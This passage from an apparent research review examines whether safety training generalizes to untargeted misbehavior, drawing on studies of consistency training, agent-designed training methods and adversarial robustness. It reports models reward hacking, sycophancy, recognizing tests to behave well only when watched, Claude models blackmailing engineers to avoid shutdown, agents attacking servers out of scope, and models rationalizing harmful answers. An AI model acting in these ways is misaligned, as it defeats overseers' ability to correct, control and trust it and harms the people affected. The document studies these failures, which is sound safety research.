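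They first considered a different explanation, based on which answers the scoring rule picks. Let η(*s*) be the probability that an answer with score *s* is misbehavior. If the method draws *k* answers and keeps the one with the highest score, then

$$P(\text{kept answer misbehaves})=\mathbb{E}\big[\eta(\max(s_1,\dots,s_k))\big]$$

Keeping the best of *k* answers tends to raise the scores in the training data, which makes misbehavior more common there if η rises with *s* and rarer if η falls. Africa and Mani measured η and found it mostly flat, varying by less than 10 percentage points, so selection alone couldn't have produced the large changes they saw. Reward hacking still fell about as much when they set *k* to 1, which removes selection altogether.

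Selection may matter more for sycophancy, which didn't increase under simple self-training. The evidence is thin, though, because in comparisons of matched runs, only one of the five methods increased sycophancy significantly more than simple self-training did.

The effect of consistency training also depends on the model's earlier training. It raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model without instruction tuning, but lowered it by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. Irpan and colleagues reported in 2025 that consistency training helps stop sycophancy. Africa and Mani point out that the models in that study usually weren't sycophantic on plain prompts, so the training reinforced good answers. The models in Africa and Mani's experiment were already sycophantic, and the training reinforced their bad answers.

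They expect that scheming, in which a model deceives people in pursuit of its own goal, is also a coherent kind of misbehavior. If so, consistency training might strengthen it, but they didn't test this.

#### Two impressive results with a possible side effect

Africa and Mani also tested two methods that train a model to respond to a prompt containing a tempting cue as it would without the cue. One method matches the model's answers, and the other matches its internal activations. The methods cut reward hacking by 48.5 and 55.2 points, respectively, and each cut emergent misalignment by about 17 points. However, they raised sycophancy by 10.0 and 18.8 points.

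These models may have lost much of their general ability. They scored about 26% and 28% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing would give 25%. Models trained with the other five methods scored about 52%. The published ability scores are not all consistent and don't include results for these models from before consistency training, so the size of any loss is uncertain. But lost ability could explain some of the fall in reward hacking. The judge for emergent misalignment also discards incoherent answers, so a damaged model could look well behaved on the few answers that remain.

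#### A side effect on harmful requests

Africa and Mani also measured compliance with harmful requests, a category their consistency training hadn't targeted. They used StrongREJECT, on which lower scores are safer. One appendix passage incorrectly describes higher scores as safer, but the main text and the relevant figure's caption are correct.

The average score rose from 0.003 before consistency training to 0.113 after it, on a scale from 0 to 1, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs. In 46.5% of runs, the misbehavior the researchers had taught the model became rarer while its compliance with harmful requests increased. The appendix presents these runs as improving on both counts because it reverses the direction of the compliance score. Runs with a larger fall in the taught misbehavior tended to have a larger rise in harmful compliance, although the correlation was weak (−0.23).

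Part of the rise may have a less worrying explanation. Before consistency training, some of these models had learned to do little except one narrow task, such as rating restaurant reviews with a number. A model like that would score near zero on StrongREJECT because its answers are useless, even if it never refuses. Consistency training may have restored some of its ability to answer requests, including harmful ones. A researcher could separate the two explanations by counting explicit refusals before and after the training.

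### Ten categories, each tested separately

Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods for ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and reward hacking. Their study covers more kinds than any of the others, but it didn't withhold any of them. For each kind, the agents searched for a method that improved three to five benchmarks, and the researchers then tested that method on another benchmark for the same misbehavior.

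In all ten cases, the method that scored highest on the agents' benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the withheld benchmark. This is good evidence that training can generalize within a category, but how far it had to generalize varied a lot. For power seeking, the withheld benchmark was a set of new games from the same collection of text adventures. For reward hacking, the agents' benchmarks tested whether a model would exploit information about how its answers were scored or tamper with the scoring rules, while the withheld benchmark was a set of text adventures in which unethical actions earn points. These tests are different enough that some researchers might put them in separate categories.

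Anthropic's summary of the study highlights deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for human researchers. Those figures come from the benchmarks on which the agents were trying to raise scores, so they don't measure transfer. The human researchers also had no chance to test and revise their ideas.

The main results don't show how fixing one failure affected the other nine. Scoring each trained model on the nine failures it wasn't trained to fix would have given 90 results about transfer between categories. Researchers would need to account for differences between models, because the study used five, including Qwen3.5-2B for sycophancy and Phi-4-mini for jailbreaks.

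#### Training on a single benchmark

When the agents optimized for only one benchmark, almost none of the improvement carried over to other benchmarks, even in the same category. Chen, Wen and Kirchner saw this with prompt injection, then repeated the experiment on a larger scale with jailbreaks. Three teams of eight agents trained and scored 453 methods in total, with each team working on a different benchmark. On its own team's benchmark, the typical agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap for HarmBench, 24.2% for JailbreakBench and 79.2% for StrongREJECT.

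The researchers then tested each team's best method on three refusal benchmarks that the team hadn't used. Each team's average score changed by at most 0.03, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For each team, scores improved on one benchmark and got worse on the other two. If each benchmark counted as a category, the transfer ratio would be close to zero.

Ordinary safety training probably generalizes better than this result suggests. Each team searched through many methods for the one that scored highest on a single benchmark, which favors methods that exploit that benchmark's peculiarities. Methods that had to improve scores on several benchmarks at once did generalize to a new one, which supports the idea that varied training transfers better.

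Higher scores on the training benchmarks also stopped predicting better behavior beyond a certain point. Chen, Wen and Kirchner audited some of the methods with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents conversations designed to provoke misbehavior and a judge rates the worst behavior from 1 to 10. For prompt injection, a method from the middle of the ranking lowered the rating by 6.2 points, and the top method lowered it by 6.6. For deception, the top method had a rating of 5.7 and the middle one 5.4, a difference well within the margin of error. They audited only four methods for each of these two failures, so they treat the pattern as an open question. It resembles the results for image classifiers under heavy L∞ training, where the score on the trained attack kept rising after robustness to other attacks had stopped improving.

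#### How a fix can spread too far

Training against a single failure can damage other behavior, as one of the agents' own methods shows. The deception benchmarks include prompts that pressure a model to say something false, such as a question followed by an offer of a tip for a pleasing answer. A simple fix is to train the model to ignore the added text and say what it believes, but the model may also start to ignore legitimate requests that users add to their questions, such as for a particular format.

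To solve this, the agent trained the model on pairs of examples that were identical except for one statement, which was true in one example and false in the other. The model had to affirm the true statement and correct the false one. Because nothing else differed within a pair, the model couldn't succeed just by ignoring the added text. The agent also included examples in which the model had to obey a harmless formatting request.

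Some damage may have remained with the final deception method, because the model's score for following instructions still fell by around 10 points, about as much as in the other nine experiments.

This example suggests that what a model learns from safety training depends on which explanations the training data rule out. A model that has learned to ignore pressure and a model that has learned not to say false things could score equally well on the deception benchmarks. Only the second would be likely to show less of a different kind of misbehavior, such as making claims that a source doesn't support.

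#### All ten failures at once

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also ran experiments that targeted all ten failures together. In one, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. The early version had received some alignment training but not most of what Anthropic normally uses. Sonnet 5 made more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours, and its best dataset had around 2,400 examples. The model trained on that dataset reached 65% on a Petri-based measure of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version of Claude Opus 4.8.

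The researchers rejected any dataset that made one of the ten failures significantly worse, because they knew that fixing one failure can worsen another. This precaution works only for failures that the developer measures, so the experiment can't show what happened to other kinds of misbehavior. Chen, Wen and Kirchner caution that their result doesn't apply directly to overall alignment.

The audit used all ten failures to choose the existing dataset, so the final model is similar to the "all categories" model in a leave-one-category-out test. To complete the test, researchers would need an equally trained baseline, and they would need to search for data again with each failure withheld in turn.

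### When models recognize the test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave well during the test and badly elsewhere. Safety training can make this worse if its scenarios look like tests, because the model may learn to behave well only in situations that look artificial in the same way. In their experiments on all ten failures, Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore also rejected training that made models more likely to recognize an evaluation.

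This problem is especially serious for a test on a withheld category. Scenarios about deception and scenarios about sabotage may have little in common except that both look like tests. A model that learned to recognize tests from the deception scenarios would then behave well in the sabotage scenarios too, which would look like transfer.

Suppose an untreated model sabotages its task in 40% of runs, and a model trained directly against sabotage does so in 5%. A third model, trained only against other categories, hasn't become any less inclined to sabotage, but it now recognizes half of the test scenarios and behaves perfectly in those. Its measured rate would be 20%, which gives a transfer ratio of (40 − 20)/(40 − 5), or 0.57, although there was no real transfer. (These numbers are invented.)

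Rejecting training that makes a model better at recognizing tests doesn't remove any ability it already had. A researcher can check whether that ability affects the results by comparing misbehavior in scenarios the model identifies as tests with misbehavior in scenarios it takes to be real. If behavior in the withheld category improves only in the scenarios identified as tests, the improvement probably won't carry over to ordinary use. The comparison is imperfect because a model may recognize a test without showing it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner recommend developing tools that turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into realistic tests that models find hard to recognize.

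## How much should the robustness record lower confidence in safety training?

The robustness record is a good reason to stop presuming that safety training reduces misbehavior it didn't target. It doesn't show that such reductions never happen, and it is a poor guide to their size. Direct tests across categories of misbehavior are few and their results are mixed, so researchers have also argued by analogy with adversarial robustness. The argument runs as follows:

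1. Defenses usually improve far more against the attacks used in training than against withheld ones.
2. Safety training resembles these defenses in whatever causes that difference.
3. So improvement on trained misbehavior is weak evidence about untrained misbehavior.

### Who draws the parallel, and why

Peng and colleagues, who proposed retraining a filter after each new jailbreak, wrote that "the situation could worryingly parallel that of adversarial robustness in computer vision". In computer vision, existing attacks often defeated new defenses once someone tuned the attacks properly. With language models, people publicly broke even representation rerouting, a strong defense, within hours of its release. This worry concerns attackers who keep trying, so it supports the argument only indirectly.

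Casper and colleagues write that adversarial training and similar methods "empirically struggle to fix failure modes that differ from the attacks used during training". Part of their explanation is that a model may memorize the training attacks or learn a superficial feature that happens to separate good answers from bad ones in the training data. They also cite earlier work that likened fine-tuning to a "wrapper" around abilities that it leaves in place. Both explanations would apply as much to training against lying as to training against jailbreaks.

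Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, gave alignment researchers the most direct warning in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He said that his field had written over nine thousand papers in ten years and made very limited progress on one small problem. He showed that changing one character of the attack code cut a model's accuracy from 92% to 5%, even though the model used an image defense published at a leading security conference. He expects alignment to be harder because nobody has a formula for whether a model has given dangerous instructions, so nobody can check a defense automatically. The 2025 paper *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* also argues that the new problems with LLMs are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than the old ones.

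The methods are similar too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that the basic defense against jailbreaks is adversarial training, as it was for images. But Carlini advised choosing a problem that doesn't contain the adversarial one, which assumes that some alignment problems don't contain it. The second premise depends on whether safety training is one of those problems.

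### Do the premises hold?

The first premise is true of most published results, but the size of the difference that "far more" describes varies widely. Training on L2 attacks achieved about half the possible gain against withheld image attacks. When Chen and colleagues added two jailbreak families to a defense's training, they got about 9% of the possible further gain against a third family. There are also clear exceptions. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), models trained on small continuous changes to their numerical inputs became substantially more robust to GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, which change the words themselves. Coverage may explain this exception.

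The second premise holds for some safety training and looks doubtful for other kinds. The best example comes from Anthropic, whose Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a first attempt to fix this by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation in scenarios much like the test. Average misbehavior across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its values lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of them lowered it to about 1%. But training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehavior in a separate automated audit, much as a defense overfitted to its training attack does little against other attacks.

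Kutasov and colleagues then tried training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. Three million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations improved the test results as much as 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios had, and the resulting model did better in the audit. The developer and the starting model were the same, so the difference probably came from the training data.

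The strongest evidence against the second premise comes from OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses and training strengthens the ones that earn reward. The researchers replaced 5% of the usual data with conversations in which the model earned reward for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 independently built evaluations. It improved by a statistically significant amount on 30 and declined significantly on 3.

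A second version used only health conversations for the 5% and still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On impossible coding tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating, its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400, where higher means less cheating. Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model on the multi-domain conversations with a reward for general helpfulness. That model showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations, so training on conversations about difficult situations wasn't enough by itself.

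These results are impressive, but they don't test a withheld category. The health version withheld a subject rather than a kind of conduct, so its gains on deception, for instance, come from an easy test. Cheating on code is further from the training data, so the gain there is more interesting. A transfer ratio also can't be calculated without models trained directly against each failure. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points over all 53 evaluations, but 3.6 points on the 16 built from real users' conversations. Refusals on the alignment evaluations rose from 13.2% to 23.9%, but that doesn't explain the gains, because the new model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the comparison included only prompts that neither model refused.

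Another OpenAI study, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), points the other way. It follows up the work of Tice and colleagues on text about well-behaved AI systems. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini and trained copies of it on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing either good or bad actions, then gave each copy the same training in reasoning. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copy trained on good behavior did best and the copy trained on bad behavior did worst. In chat evaluations, the two scored about the same on most tests. In tasks where the models acted as agents, neither differed clearly from a copy trained on no such documents. The effect faded as the tests became less like the training data, as the coverage explanation would predict.

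Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would depend on how well performance in one category normally predicts performance in another. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a large set of alignment evaluations and found an average rank correlation of 0.107 between pairs of evaluations. A correlation of that size accounts for about 1% of the variation in rank, so a good score on one evaluation is usually a very poor predictor of the score on another. Some groups of evaluations were more strongly correlated, however, and a single common factor explained 28.2% of the variation, compared with 15% to 21% expected by chance. Jagadeesh and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the evaluations partly measure shared traits. The models differ in size, age and much else, so the correlations don't isolate the effect of safety training.

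### When nobody is attacking

A robustness test measures what happens when someone searches for the most damaging input. Much misbehavior arises in ordinary use, so a poor record on these tests doesn't imply frequent misbehavior. For example, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues found that an undefended image classifier beat an adversarially trained one under random distortions but collapsed under optimized ones. According to the blog post *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), language models have become better aligned on several measures as they have grown more capable, but adversarial robustness remains unsolved.

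But if a reward has a flaw, reinforcement learning will itself tend to find and strengthen behavior that exploits it, which puts the model in the attacker's position. Reward models are among the systems vulnerable to attack, and FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that the vulnerability of all current systems poses serious problems for existing alignment proposals.

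Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, show how quickly such exploits appear. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in coding environments that rewarded cheating. Its cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks withheld from training rose from 3% to 38%. Models that had first learned a rule against gaming evaluations also learned to cheat.

Carlini gives another reason to study the worst case. If an adversary can't make a model deceive its user, the model is very unlikely to do so by accident. But an adversary's success doesn't show that the same failure will happen by chance.

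The parallel with attacks is therefore closer for misbehavior that earns reward than for misbehavior that doesn't. Kutasov and colleagues make a similar distinction about their own results. They don't believe their methods would reduce the risk of a model learning to exploit rewards in environments that encourage it.

### Knowing what harm is

An image classifier can separate two classes using faint pixel patterns that no person would notice. A language model, by contrast, was trained on a lot of text about harm and honesty, so training it not to tell one kind of lie could change how it treats lying in general. Emergent misalignment makes this plausible, since it shows that narrow training can change behavior well beyond the subject of the training. Jagadeesh and colleagues had this possibility in mind when they rewarded traits instead of correct answers to particular tasks.

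A model can recognize that an action is out of scope and still take it. In 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although, as Khursheed and colleagues note, the agents' own reasoning had recorded that the attack was out of scope. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that the agents respected a boundary against manipulating people but took other actions that were out of scope and against the spirit of the values they had learned elsewhere. He thinks rewarding a model for following written rules can work very well on average, but that it depends heavily on what the training covered and how well the model generalizes from it. The incident shows that a model can follow one rule while breaking a neighboring one, though a single incident can't show how the agents would have behaved with less safety training.

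Good behavior can also be tied to an incidental detail. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 an opportunity to sabotage cancer research, and it misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. They suspect that some of what the model learned in safety training is tied to the Claude character, and that outside it the model falls back on expectations about AI that it learned from stories. A person who understood why sabotage was wrong wouldn't act differently under another name.

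### Written principles

A sentence such as "do not help anyone cause serious harm" applies to cases its writer never imagined, which a list of pixel attacks can't do. Several recent experiments suggest that models can make use of this generality. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) trained small add-ons for a language model on synthetic text about a set of principles. The text contained no harmful requests or jailbreaks, yet the add-ons made the model better at resisting jailbreaks, especially in long conversations. Increasing the add-ons' strength improved the defense further but made the model somewhat less likely to comply with harmless requests.

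*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to reason about whatever principles appear in its instructions. The model then committed fewer serious violations of principles absent from its training, including in finance and medicine, which the training hadn't covered. Someone still has to write the new principle, so the method helps more with misbehavior that developers can describe but haven't trained against than with misbehavior they haven't foreseen.

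Written principles can also change what a language model learns from examples, and a classifier trained on altered pictures gets no such guidance. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a set of principles before training them on examples of good behavior. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which principles the documents described.

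All this depends on the model treating a principle as relevant to a given case. Khursheed and colleagues taught gpt-oss-20b a short constitution, including a rule against causing harm. They then used reinforcement learning to reward answers to harmful requests, but only when the requests were rewritten as math problems. After 60 steps, the model without constitution training gave seriously harmful answers to 82% of withheld requests in that form, up from 8%. The constitution-trained models reached 60% at the same point and nearly matched the other model by step 120.

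The models still recalled their rules, but before 92% of their harmful answers, their reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't cover the request. In one case, the argument was that a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". The original model, which was less familiar with the rules, produced such arguments before 34% of its harmful answers.

This is a harsher test than checking whether principles generalize to cases not covered in training, because the training directly rewarded breaking them. The constitution had a more lasting effect in another experiment. After training that rewarded cheating on coding tasks, constitution-trained models still cheated less than the original on short written tasks, which were unlike anything in that training.

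Khursheed and colleagues also ran something close to a leave-one-category-out test. They trained a model on the constitution without the rule against harm, and it learned to answer harmful requests about as slowly as models trained with the rule. If slower learning counts as the benefit, the transfer ratio is close to 1. But the original model had no extra training, so the delay may have come from extra training in general rather than from the other four rules.

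### Two kinds of distance

Robustness researchers group attacks by the form of the input, such as a warped picture or an encoded request, while safety researchers group misbehavior by what the model does, such as deceiving or sabotaging. No common scale exists for comparing the step from L2 attacks to warping with the step from sycophancy to sabotage. The gains against withheld attacks therefore don't predict how much training against one category of misbehavior would reduce another.

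The format of a task still affects whether a model misbehaves. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of the safety training was chat without tools, and Kutasov and colleagues think this gap was largely responsible for the blackmail. They later added tool definitions to existing training prompts and varied the accompanying instructions, but left the users' harmful requests unchanged. Although the models never needed the tools, their behavior in agent-style tests improved faster than with the plain chat prompts. A model can therefore behave well in the format it was trained on and fail to do so in a new one, just as a jailbreak defense can fail when a familiar request arrives in code. A new kind of misbehavior in deployment may differ from the training data in both format and conduct.

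The argument could work without a common scale if it were limited to the claim that the benefits of training shrink with distance from the trained cases. OpenAI's experiment with documents about AI supports this weaker claim. But nobody knows how far an unforeseen misbehavior is from the trained ones, and the claim isn't useful without that knowledge.

### What a pass is worth

A good result on a withheld category is much stronger evidence that safety training generalized than a good result on the trained categories, as an invented example shows. Suppose safety training either made a model less inclined to misbehave in general or fixed only the trained categories. The model passes a category if its rate of misbehavior there is below an agreed level. If the change was general, the model has a 95% chance of passing the trained categories and an 80% chance of passing a withheld one. If the change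 was narrow, the chances are 90% and 20%.

Bayes' rule gives the odds of a general change after a pass:

$$\frac{P(\text{general}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{narrow}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{general})}{P(\text{narrow})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{general})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{narrow})}$$

A pass on the trained categories multiplies the odds that the change was general by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. A pass on the withheld category multiplies them by 0.80/0.20, or 4, and a failure there divides them by 4. The table shows these updates for two readers, one who presumes that safety training generalizes and starts 80% confident that the change was general, and one who gives weight to the robustness record and starts at 40%. The last two columns assume that the two results are independent given whether the change was general or narrow.

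| Starting confidence (%) | After a pass on trained categories (%) | Then a pass on a withheld category (%) | Or a failure on it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80.9 | 94.4 | 51.4 |
| 40 | 41.3 | 73.8 | 15.0 |

The pass on trained categories changes each reader's confidence by about one point, so they disagree about as much as before. The withheld test changes the doubtful reader's confidence by more than 30 points. The robustness record therefore matters most when nobody has run a withheld test, because a reader's confidence then depends almost entirely on what they assumed beforehand.

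The 40% starting point doesn't follow from the record. A reader might start higher after giving more weight to the health experiment of Jagadeesh and colleagues, or lower after giving more weight to the fading effect of OpenAI's documents. The value of the withheld test also depends on the chance that a narrow fix would pass it. That chance might be 60% rather than 20% if the withheld category closely resembles a trained one, or if the model can tell that it is being tested. A pass would then multiply the odds by only 1.33 and leave the doubtful reader at 48%.

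The same distinction applies to optimistic claims. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the problem increasingly looks solvable because simple interventions work so well. His main example is that blackmail and similar behavior in Anthropic's tests fell to essentially zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there. But Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 achieved this by training on scenarios resembling the test, so its result shows success on a kind of scenario it was trained on. In situations far from that training, they report, it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

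Leike's better evidence comes from the automated audits, which cover many kinds of scenario. Sonnet 4.5 did much better in these than its predecessors, and Opus 4.5 did better still. Leike adds that alignment is still "on easy mode", since people can read and understand what today's models produce. In the discussion under *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, similarly considers current models quite well aligned and expects the problem to get harder.
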